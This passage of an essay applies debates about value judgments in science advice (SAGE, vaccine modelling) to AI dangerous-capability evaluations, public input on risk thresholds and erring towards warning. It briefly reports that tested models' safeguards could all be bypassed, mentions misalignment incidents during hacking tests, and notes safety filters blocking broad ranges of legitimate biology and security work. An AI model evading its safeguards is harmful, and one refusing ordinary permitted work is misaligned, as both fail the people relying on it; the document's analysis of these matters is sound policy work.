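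Jeffrey's answer is reasonable as an account of what scientists believe, because people can be 5% confident of something without having any further opinion about the number. It works less well for a published report, because an evaluator has to stop testing at some point and decide that the estimate is good enough for others to rely on. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, point out that an analyst can consider more or fewer sources of error and can state a probability more or less precisely, with advantages and disadvantages either way.

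The form of a report can also require a value judgment. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers must make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. An adviser might put a risk at 7% but have to fill in a template that offers only "low", "medium" and "high". Whichever word the adviser chooses will worry some readers more than the number would have, and others less.

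### Hedging until the claim is safe

In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal without relying on exact probabilities. He argued that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the fact that plutonium is toxic, at which point nobody needs to weigh the harm of being wrong. They can do this by giving a range, describing an outcome as possible, or making the claim conditional ("if you accept this error rate, then ..."). His main example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its authors, under which they should match the kind of statement they make to how much they know.

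Hedging a claim can also make it less useful. An evaluator who had tested whether a model could help amateurs make a biological weapon might write any of these:

- The model cannot help amateurs make a biological weapon.
- The probability that it can is between 1% and 8%.
- It scored below human novices on our 100 questions, with the prompts we tried.
- We cannot rule out that it would help.

The first statement is the most useful and the easiest to get wrong. The last is almost certainly true, but it is true of nearly any model, so it would not help anyone decide what to do. Hicks and colleagues see a conflict here between being informative and avoiding error. How much evaluators should hedge depends on whether a false statement or an uninformative one would harm readers more, and evidence about the model cannot settle that.

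The third statement shows Betz's method at its best, because it is both secure and informative. But it is about a quiz, and the minister wanted to know about weapons. Someone still has to judge how strong the quiz results are as evidence about weapons, and the minister is probably worse at this than the evaluator.

### "Advisers advise and ministers decide"

Margaret Thatcher coined this slogan in 1989, and Chris Whitty used it to describe SAGE's relationship with the government during the pandemic. Neil Ferguson similarly told a parliamentary committee in March 2020, "To be clear, SAGE does not recommend policy." He said the group judged the science and explained what effect different measures might have.

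Birch calls this kind of advice normatively light, meaning that it endorses no course of action and keeps to statements such as "if you do this, we expect that to happen". Normatively heavy advice endorses an option, which implies that the alternatives are worse. Even light advice involves some values, because the adviser has to decide which options are worth mentioning. Some advice is hard to classify, but the distinction is clear enough to compare SAGE's record with Ferguson's description.

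SAGE's advice was mostly light until the end of February. A draft of 26 February called it "a political decision" whether to begin with strict measures and relax them or to begin with a few and add more. Birch observes that the question was only partly political, because the answer depended both on how much people valued their freedom and on which sequence would control the virus better. Epidemiologists knew more about the second matter than ministers did. Birch calls questions like this mixed judgments. If advisers leave a mixed judgment entirely to ministers, they also leave them the scientific part, which the advisers are better able to judge.

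On 4 March a draft still stated that SAGE had not recommended any package of measures. The next day's minutes recorded that "the science supports" isolating people with symptoms along with their families. Birch considers this phrase borderline between light and heavy advice, because it singles out a policy without quite telling the government to adopt it. The modelling subgroup's call for suppression on 16 March was plainly heavy. Ferguson's account therefore fairly described SAGE in February but not in March.

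Birch does not blame the advisers for this. He thinks advisers should normally keep their advice light, but may recommend a policy outright in an emergency that meets three conditions. They must have good reason to believe that one action is the best way to avert a terrible outcome. A neutral list of options must be unlikely to get leaders to take that action. The outcome must also be catastrophic enough to outweigh the duty to leave such choices to accountable politicians. He judges that the advice of 16 March met these conditions.

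Birch thinks SAGE's advice of 5 March did not qualify for his exception, because the advisers considered too narrow a set of options and so had no good reason to think their plan was the best. They presumably believed at the time that they had good reason. Birch could identify the mistake afterwards from the minutes, but advisers using his exception would have to notice such a mistake during the emergency.

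### When advisers have no probabilities to give

Jeffrey's division of labour requires scientists to supply probabilities, but Bradley and Roussos argue that scientists could not do so with any confidence during the pandemic. Early on there were too few tests to count infections, so modellers had to estimate them from the number of people who fell ill. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the resulting uncertainty with the recorded share of infected people who died, which was over 10% in Italy and just over 1% in Germany. Differences in testing probably explain much of the gap.

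Better data would not have fixed every problem with the early pandemic models. They left out deaths from other illnesses in overwhelmed hospitals, and the tendency of frightened people to stay home without being told to. Governments had rarely tried the proposed measures in similar conditions, so modellers had little evidence to check their estimates against.

Forecasting deaths was also difficult because the number would depend on what the government did, and the government was waiting for the advice before deciding. Advisers could not sensibly put a probability on a decision that their own work was supposed to inform. SAGE mostly offered plausible scenarios instead, but a minister cannot judge whether to risk an outcome just from knowing that it is plausible.

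Bradley and Roussos recommend giving ministers the full range of plausible results and saying how confident the scientists are in that range. Suppose the results are estimates of R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If the plausible values range from 1 to 3, the epidemic may already have stopped growing. If they range from 2 to 3, infections are at least doubling with each round of transmission. A report that gave only the worst case would give R as 3 in both situations.

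For an AI evaluator, this might mean estimating a 0.5% to 5% probability that a model is dangerous. A regulator with a cut-off of 10% can approve the release, since even the highest estimate is below it. If the cut-off is 1%, the estimates fall on both sides of it, and the regulator also has to decide how cautious to be when the experts cannot narrow the range. The Philosophers' Magazine article argues that democratic debate, not modellers, should settle that question.

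The view is therefore still tenable under deep uncertainty, though decision-makers have a harder job than Jeffrey imagined. Experts also still have to judge for themselves which possibilities are too remote to include in the range. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, required a reasonable worst case to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance.

### AI evaluators that give no verdict

Some prominent AI evaluators work roughly as this view recommends. Staff at the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), the British government's testing body, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported in 2024 that the institute's results did not formally designate systems "safe" or "unsafe". In *The AI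 Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the institute describes evaluations as giving governments an empirical basis "to decide if, when and how to intervene".

The AI Security Institute kept to this approach when it published a survey of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the survey is not meant to recommend policy, predict the future or assess real-world risks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* also warns that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

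In one of its experiments, people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable set (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), that would mean about 54% of the AI group succeeded, with an interval from about 41% to 66%. Two readers could accept all of these numbers and still disagree about whether the public should have access to such models.

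According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute added in July 2026 that people reading results on hacking ability should always consider how much computing the evaluators paid for, since low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is.

In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) set itself a similarly limited task when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its stated aims were to assess the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, and to compare it with earlier leading models from the United States and China. Neither aim requires judging whether the model is safe. The non-profit evaluator METR has also been modest about its role. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited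 anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

These policies fit the value-free ideal, but the British AI Security Institute gives a different reason for its own. It declines to certify models because the science is too young, and does not argue that such verdicts belong to elected politicians. That reason would disappear if the tests improved. In *Early lessons*, the institute describes a "gold standard" with thresholds for unacceptable outcomes, and it hopes to define in advance which test results would count as crossing its own capability thresholds. A result that crossed such a threshold would be close to a verdict, though the institute also thinks governments should have a significant role in setting thresholds.

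AI developers have to decide whether to release a model, so they cannot only report evidence. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments that can establish that a model's risk is acceptable, for example by showing that the model is less capable than an earlier one the developer judged safe. It recommends some separation between the people who assess models and the people who build them, and clear accountability for decisions based on the results. This is the same division of labour inside a company, where the accountability argument is weaker because voters cannot remove a chief executive. Keeping values out of the evaluators' report then moves the choice from one group of unelected people to another.

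### The choice of what to test

The British institute is restrained about giving verdicts, but it makes value judgments when it chooses what to test. In *Early lessons*, it explains that it concentrates on risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise, and work that others are not already doing. These priorities are sensible, but a government that worried more about unemployment than about biological weapons would want different tests, and confidence intervals around the existing results would not show what was missing.

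CAISI's comparison of American and Chinese models is useful to officials concerned with national competition. A hospital choosing a model would probably prefer a comparison of how often each one gives dangerous medical advice. Evaluators make the same kind of choice about what to measure when they divide their budgets. Disclosing how much computing they used for a hacking test helps readers interpret the result, but spending more on that test may leave less for other tests.

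Value judgments can also re-enter through the wording of results. The UK government announced that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards, after noting that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time testers needed to find a general way around the safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Whether this is a huge stride depends on how patient attackers are and how much harm they could do. An editor could easily have removed the phrase, but editing can't remove the value judgments involved in choosing what to test.

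Defenders of the value-free ideal can give the reply Rudner described, that choosing a topic comes before the science. Carrier (2021) develops a version of this reply in *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* He accepts that values determine which questions and evidence matter, but holds that society has the right to choose those values. Advisers can treat these values as a commission, or state them as separate premises without endorsing them, and then work out several policies that serve different goals.

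Leaving values to others works well for large choices. A minister can ask for tests of biological risk and take responsibility for that priority. It is less practical for the many small decisions that follow, such as which laboratory mistakes to ask about, which novices to recruit and when to stop improving the prompts. A minister who tried to make them all would be running the evaluation. Such decisions, which Hicks and colleagues call unforced choices, also occur in definitions, models and data analysis.

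Officials can also choose badly what to commission, as when they did not ask SAGE's modellers for mild Omicron scenarios. The modellers respected the division between science and politics, which made their work less useful.

*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) raises the further objection that the ideal defeats itself. There is almost always a reasonable technical case for another method or more data, so anyone with enough money and connections can find a qualified expert to dispute an unwelcome result. A company that wanted to release a model could commission a long critique of the evaluators' sample size when its real disagreement was about how much risk the public should bear. If the evaluators were allowed to discuss only facts, they would have to answer the critique and could not address the real disagreement.

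## The view that the people affected should share in the value judgments

If evaluators cannot avoid value judgments and ministers cannot make them all, the people affected could help make them. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2005 that the public should take part in research as well as in the decisions that follow from it. Harvard and Winsberg have applied her argument to health models.

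Proponents argue that all research involves value judgments, and that scientific training does not make people better at making them. An epidemiologist knows more than a bus driver about how a virus spreads, but not about how much a lost year of school matters compared with a death. Experts who settle such questions among themselves impose their values on everyone else, and Douglas thinks no theory of democracy permits this.

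Other democratic arguments focus on the final decision. Consulting the public may make a policy more acceptable or more legitimate, or bring in information that officials lack. A critic can accept all this and still want to keep the public out of the modelling, since people can discuss the results afterwards. Douglas answers that by then the modellers have already decided which outcomes to count, and nobody can discuss a figure that the model never produced. She therefore wants public values brought "into the heart of technical judgment", a phrase that Harvard and colleagues quote with approval. They contrast it with professional guidelines for health economists, which ask whether a model includes everything "considered important by experts".

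### The AstraZeneca model

In April 2021, three researchers modelled whether front-line workers in British Columbia should get the AstraZeneca vaccine immediately or wait. One of them, Amin Adibi, then worked with Stephanie Harvard and colleagues to identify the value judgments in the model.

The model compared the two options by deaths across the province and by each person's risk of dying. It covered infections, hospital admissions, deaths, long COVID and cases of the rare clotting disorder. It left out costs and the vaccine's non-fatal side effects, such as heavy menstrual bleeding, which seemed to be more common with AstraZeneca. It also left out race, income, postcode, household size and any detail about occupation beyond front-line work, so it could not show whether vaccinating crowded households first would save more lives.

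Modellers often leave something out for lack of good data. Harvard and colleagues argue that this is still a choice. The modellers who left out race could have used weaker data or data from elsewhere, or decided that a model without it was too incomplete to build.

The danger of waiting depends on how fast the virus is spreading. The modellers tried three values of R, the number of new infections per infected person: 1.15, 1.35 and 1.5. After ten rounds of transmission, a single case leads to about 4, 20 or 58 new cases per round. Infections grow at all three values, but in northern British Columbia the official estimate of R that April was between 0.93 and 1.02, so infections there were roughly steady or falling. Someone in the north who worked from home and met few people could reasonably have decided to wait for another vaccine, but none of the model's results applied to that person.

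Which official estimate of the clotting risk a person uses could also change their decision. The estimates are about 1.4 deaths per million people vaccinated on the European figures and 4 on the Canadian ones. The gap comes more from the share of cases that are fatal (21% against 40%) than from how common the disorder is. Suppose a healthy person's risk of dying from COVID while waiting is 3 in a million (an invented figure). Taking the vaccine is then the safer choice under the European estimate but not under the Canadian one.

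Reporting both estimates lets readers see this. For readers who fear that the rate is higher than either estimate, Harvard and colleagues suggest a threshold analysis, which finds the value at which the answer changes. If 40% of cases are fatal, waiting becomes safer for the imaginary person once the disorder affects more than about 1 in 133,000 people. Readers can then consider how sure they are that the true rate is lower.

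The modellers' mixed claim was that the benefits "far outweigh the risk" for society as a whole, and also personally for people over 40 and for those over 30 in high-risk areas. The claim rests on counting deaths. Counting side effects, or the months of illness that some COVID survivors have, would change the comparison. Someone also has to decide how large a margin counts as "far", and how strong the evidence must be to publish the claim.

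The claim also covers two comparisons that can give different results. Vaccinating everyone may save the most lives in the province while slightly raising the risk for some of the people vaccinated. Some people think everyone has a duty to accept a small extra risk to protect others, while others consider vaccination a personal choice. Harvard and colleagues hypothesize that modellers who mainly want to save the most lives would be less likely to include variables that give some readers a reason to refuse vaccination. This has some indirect support from interviews in which health economists said they had left age and sex out of models to prevent discrimination.

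Members of the public could have said whether they minded the missing household sizes, or which clotting rates they wanted to see. The study is strong evidence that the model contained value judgments, but because the modellers did not formally involve the public, it cannot show that a public panel would have made different ones, or that these would have made the model more useful.

### Who is missing from AI benchmarks

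Critics of AI benchmarks have recently made a similar argument. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* finds a strong consensus among them that benchmarks are "normative instruments", which promote a particular view of the world while seeming only to measure. The review covers about 100 publications chosen because they criticise benchmarks, so this agreement is not surprising. It also reports that safety tests deal almost entirely with English and that minorities are often under-represented in the data. One study it covers compared existing medical benchmarks with the tasks doctors wanted AI to help with. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the doctors' needs, and none covered the tasks for which they most urgently wanted help.

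*The Benchmark Trap* goes further and calls benchmarks a source of oppression, in the sense developed by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. A few elite institutions, mostly Western, create the most popular benchmarks. Developers train their models to score well on them, and because data is expensive, they have little reason to collect any that won't raise their scores. As a result, people outside the West and speakers of languages with little digital text get worse models. The paper also counts among the oppressed smaller laboratories that cannot afford to compete, researchers whose work no leaderboard measures, poorly paid workers who label data, and users who have to take the scores on trust.

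Its evidence includes an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. It also cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. These findings are good evidence that many benchmarks are narrow and poorly checked, but much weaker evidence for the paper's claim that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and keep outsiders away, because a test with a disputed definition can still measure something useful.

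*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* reaches a similar conclusion by conceptual argument. It holds that nobody can call a system aligned without saying "for whom, and at what cost". One of its examples is software that predicts crime from biased arrest records, where the communities most affected by the software have the least power to correct it.

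*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) uses an audit of two datasets to argue that affected communities should help define what counts as a correct answer. It focuses particularly on knowledge that benchmarks tend to miss, such as oral traditions and disputed histories. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes that researchers pair every overall score with at least one evaluation in which affected communities decide what success means. It also recommends that designers start with the people whom speech systems currently fail.

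In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) prefers to describe a model's values without judging them. Her benchmark compares a model's answers with answers people in many countries gave to the World Values Survey. The model's answers on whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Such a result shows whose views a model resembles, but it would not help a developer decide how much risk to accept, because the developer has to choose one answer and act on it.

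Most of this work is about tests of knowledge, language and fairness. Tests for dangerous capabilities are more likely to leave out a kind of harm than a group of people, so public input on them would matter most in deciding which harms to test for.

### What the public has been asked

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an attempt to get that kind of input from the public. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, matched to the census, voted on pairs of statements about what it would take to make AI safe for the public. Each statement's score reflected how often it won. The organisers, a non-profit group, wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants wrote the other 44. The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants.

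The winning statement was about people relying too much on a technology they do not understand. Misuse ranked highest among the specific risks, but participants cared more about good oversight than about any single danger. Six of them then met OpenAI, which had agreed in advance to consider the findings and respond. One participant compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes, and worried about losing the ability to think independently.

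The organisers recommended new evaluations for overreliance. OpenAI agreed that the problem needed "more thorough evaluation" and said its GPT-4 system card already discussed it. In its published response, OpenAI did not commit to a particular test, a score that would cause concern or a date. The public had influenced the agenda, but OpenAI still decided how to respond.

The organisers also made value judgments. They removed statements they could not act on, including the view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". That was sensible for an exercise about designing tests, but it meant participants could not vote for the most cautious option.

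OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, on how models should behave, not how to evaluate them. Participants ranked four answers to each of a set of prompts, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's written rules. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

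Evidence of public views on acceptable risk comes mostly from surveys. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. That expectation would be hard to turn into a risk threshold. The risk of dying on a commercial flight is about 1 in 30 million, but it is unclear whether the AI equivalent of a flight is a conversation, a year of use or the release of a new model.

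Another of the survey's questions is much easier to use. About 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Supporting the delay makes sense only for someone who thinks the catastrophe would be at least 22 times as bad as the delay (1 divided by the 0.045 reduction in risk). The cut-off formula needs this ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm, so ordinary people can supply that value judgment. However, Noetel is arguing for stricter regulation, and the question gave respondents exact probabilities that no evaluator has. People might also answer differently after hearing from someone whose illness a delayed AI system could have helped to cure.

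It is not clear where a company's safety policy would use the public's view of how much risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of twelve AI companies. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A member of the public can dispute a number like 1 in 10,000 much more easily than a word like "severe" that the company has not defined.

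### Wishful thinking and delay

People defend the value-free ideal largely because they fear wishful thinking, which is accepting a claim because one wants it to be true. Letting the public share in the value judgments could increase that risk. For example, patients desperate for a new drug may want its trial to count as a success.

Harvard and colleagues reply that someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, whether or not the public is involved. A panel that sets this standard can demand 99% confidence before anyone calls a model safe, but it cannot change the evidence by turning a score of 64% into 50%. This is a good reply as long as the panel sets its standard before seeing the result, but it works less well for choices about what to include. A panel eager for people to get vaccinated might leave out the same variables that Harvard and colleagues suspect some modellers of avoiding.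 Their remedy is to involve people with different values and social positions, who are more likely to object to such omissions.

Participation can also make a test more accurate. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) found that people judging images of their own culture noticed things that reference pictures and automated scoring missed. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) combines data from a community with expert judgment to test healthcare chatbots. In both cases the participants knew relevant things that the researchers did not. Few members of the public know anything about growing viruses, so on a bioweapons panel they would mostly contribute their values.

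Consultation also takes time. The AstraZeneca model addressed a decision in mid-April 2021, and Canada's advisory committee updated its advice on 3 May. A panel that took three months would have reported too late to inform either. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that slowness is an advantage when an assembly is deciding how much risk a society will bear, because that work does not usually involve diagnosing an urgent technical problem. Once a year, a panel could decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and evaluators could apply its answer to each new model.

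A panel, like a minister, does not have time to make the hundreds of smaller choices inside a test. Evaluators could use a sensitivity analysis to find the few that change the conclusion and bring only those to the panel. Cheaper tools would also help. *MonitrLLM* (2026) offers a free browser extension and supporting software that let a community evaluate models on its own tasks, by its own definition of success.

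### Panels, secrets and disagreement

A panel may not resemble the people it speaks for. The six Americans who met OpenAI had volunteered, and the organisers chose them after short conversations with the first few who responded. OpenAI's later exercise required participants to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a better method. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado AI law. The organisers compared the results with control groups, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. Even if both samples were perfectly random, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way for the group of 202 and 14 for the group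 of 52.

Defenders of participation can point out that a company's own staff are far less representative than any of these groups. That is a strong reason to listen to a panel but a weaker reason to let it decide, particularly when a national panel would be accepting risks on behalf of people in other countries.

Weapons tests raise a further problem, because publishing the questions could help an attacker. The Collective Intelligence Project faced a milder version of this problem when it asked companies to show that they enforce their rules against misuse. It suggested that they publish totals without the sensitive details and ask outside experts to vouch for the rest. A similar division might work for evaluations, with the public choosing which harms to test for and how cautious to be, and people with security clearance writing the questions. Some value judgments would stay hidden, such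 as which laboratory skills the test covers. A small panel with clearance could review those, but the vetting would make the panel less representative of the public.

Even the members of a well-chosen panel with full access would disagree with each other. Harvard and colleagues admit that deciding whose values to use gets harder as more kinds of people join in. They suggest starting with people whom racism, sexism, colonialism and other injustices have kept out. This conflicts with the idea of a panel that mirrors the population, because it deliberately gives some groups more weight than their numbers would give them. The case for doing so is stronger for a speech system that fails people with a particular accent, who bear most of the harm, than for an engineered pandemic, which could kill anyone.

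Caution has disadvantages for some people too. One participant in the 2023 exercise was visually impaired and relied heavily on AI, but also wanted companies to develop it responsibly. A delayed release might harm that person more than it would harm most of the panel. In Noetel's survey, half the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. People who disagreed about the risk of the AstraZeneca vaccine could make different choices for themselves, but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe caused by an AI model. Any cut-off a panel chose would therefore also apply to people who had rejected it.

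## The view that evaluators should err towards warning

Some people think the cut-off for alarm should be low, whoever sets it. In their view, evaluators who are unsure whether a model is dangerous should warn that it may be, and the developer should have to show that it is safe enough.

### The burden of proof

A developer that holds back a safe model can release it later, but nobody can undo the release of a virus. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) singles out biological weapons partly because an infection could spread far beyond its first target. Anthropic considers such an attack unlikely, but in the cut-off formula a very large M (the harm from a miss) justifies acting on a small probability.

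Tests are also better at showing what a model can do than what it can't, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better prompts or tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds. In one early test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory errors in software. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts.

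Waiting for better evidence does more harm when the danger is growing quickly, as it was in March 2020. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a British finding from May 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models can finish alone was doubling every few months. If it doubled every four months, then by the end of an eight-month study the newest models could finish tasks four times as long as those the tested models could finish.

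Anthropic wrote this burden of proof into its safety policy. Anthropic says stronger protections apply to a model that reaches a capability threshold or that the company has not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. The word "sufficiently" matters because no amount of testing rules out a capability completely. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. They think this is feasible against amateurs but much harder against governments.

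### Recommending action in an emergency

Birch defends plain warnings in a narrower set of cases. His three conditions for recommending a single policy outright apply to what he calls advice "in extremis", given when a significant fraction of a country's people are in immediate peril and no existing plan covers the risk. He adapts the idea from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that leaders may break their community's ordinary moral rules when the community is about to be destroyed.

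Advisers cannot control how ministers react, but Birch thinks ministers are much more likely to take an action if they are told "do this now" than if they are given a long account of the alternatives. He argues that SAGE could permissibly have recommended all five measures on its September 2020 shortlist, of which the government adopted one. Ministers would then have had to adopt them or be seen to ignore their own advisers.

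In return, advisers who recommend a measure should describe the circumstances in which everyone would regret it. For example, closing schools would hurt children for nothing if far more people had already caught the virus without symptoms than anyone believed. Advisers who recommend closing schools should say so, and explain why that many undetected infections are unlikely.

Some philosophers, including Winsberg, object that the assumptions in the Imperial College model were too tentative to justify the recommendation based on it. Birch replies that many other models, along with the news from Wuhan and Lombardy, also suggested that hospitals would be overwhelmed.

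Few AI evaluations meet Birch's definition of an emergency, because the peril is rarely immediate and the leading developers already have policies for what to do when a model crosses a threshold. His exception for emergencies therefore gives little support to routine warnings, which have to be justified by the burden of proof. But the duty he proposes to describe possible regret applies well to these warnings. An evaluator who recommends holding a model back can say what people would lose if it turned out to be safe. The cautious choice is also not always obvious, since fear of an autumn wave led SAGE to hold back in spring.

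### Decisions made when nobody could rule out the danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include stronger defences against theft of the model and filters to block help with biological weapons. These protections are required for models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. After its previous model, it had decided to protect the next one in advance, partly so that it could improve the safeguards before it needed them.

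Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk, so Opus 4's result was in the acceptable range. Every participant also made critical errors, but Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out the danger.

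With groups this small, that was reasonable. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and if the true averages lay at opposite ends of those margins, the uplift could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. But the same rough calculation gives up to 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time without the extra protections. Sonnet 4's measured uplift was only 1.7, and it did worse than Opus 4 on other tests. On one virology task, where a score above 0.8 suggested danger, Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and Opus 4 scored 0.83. Anthropic evidently weighed all its results together when deciding what it could rule out.

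Two months later, OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run programs, as "High" in biological and chemical capability, the first model to get that label. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines High as meaningful help to a novice in causing severe biological harm, and says there was no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give such help. The agent answered 4 of 10 very hard biology questions correctly, while an earlier model averaged 1.5. It was still worse than the typical expert at correcting faulty laboratory instructions, and outside experts thought its mistakes could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

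OpenAI reasoned that each recent model had been only slightly better than the last, but that these small improvements could add up to take a model past the threshold. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that releasing the agent without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI applied the same label to GPT-5 in August, again without definitive evidence.

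OpenAI used a more explicit rule when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It had found that past attacks that did severe harm all required the same three skills, so it set a test for each. A model that fails any test probably isn't High, but one that passes all three only might be, since the tests are easier than real attacks, partly because nobody is defending the simulated network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this model was the first to pass all three. OpenAI had judged its predecessor not consistent enough, though it scored 87% on the consistency test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts at each).

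The best evidence for erring towards warning comes from Astra, another OpenAI model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by 1 September Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, and OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. If OpenAI had waited for that proof, the paused work could have continued under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

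Developers do not always resolve doubt this way. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the company's next biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had reasoned as it did about Opus 4, that much doubt might have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed. Uncertainty did change its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, which it raised from "very low" to "low" with Claude Mythos 5.1 because incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain.

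### Danger compared with what people can already do

On the marginal-risk view, evaluators should measure how much danger a model adds to what people could do without it. CSIS pictures a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group, and the ladder is their money, skill, materials and staff. AI can add rungs to the ladder, but a novice with excellent advice would still need a laboratory, while a state weapons programme might need only the advice.

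By this standard, the evidence behind the biological warnings of 2025 looks weaker. In the British experiment on recovering a virus, the people who did better with AI only had to write instructions. CSIS also describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants that used leading models from mid-2025, about when Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent came out. In that trial, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task.

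The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but not against a smaller one. For example, imagine it had two equal groups, and 5% of people finished the task without AI and 10% with it (both figures are invented). The difference would not have been statistically significant, even though AI had doubled the success rate.

Anthropic accepts that evaluations should measure added risk, which is why it compared Opus 4 with the internet. In 2024 it also ran a small laboratory trial, with eight participants and basic procedures, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. A sceptic could find this reassuring, but Anthropic took it as a sign that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts believe, and so as a reason to keep investigating.

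How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline. A model may add a lot to what people can do with the internet and almost nothing to what they can do with last month's rival model. The second comparison is the right one for deciding whether a single release makes a difference. But if every developer uses it, each can add a little danger and none is held responsible for the total. Five successive models that each make an attacker 15% more likely to succeed than the one before will together double the attacker's chances. OpenAI's argument about small steps addresses this problem. Anthropic avoided it in the Opus 4 tests by measuring success against the tools available in 2023, although a fixed baseline becomes less realistic as attackers get better tools elsewhere.

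### What false alarms cost

When a developer restricts a harmless model, the safeguards hinder legitimate users without preventing any attacks. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions triggers a switch to a weaker model. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

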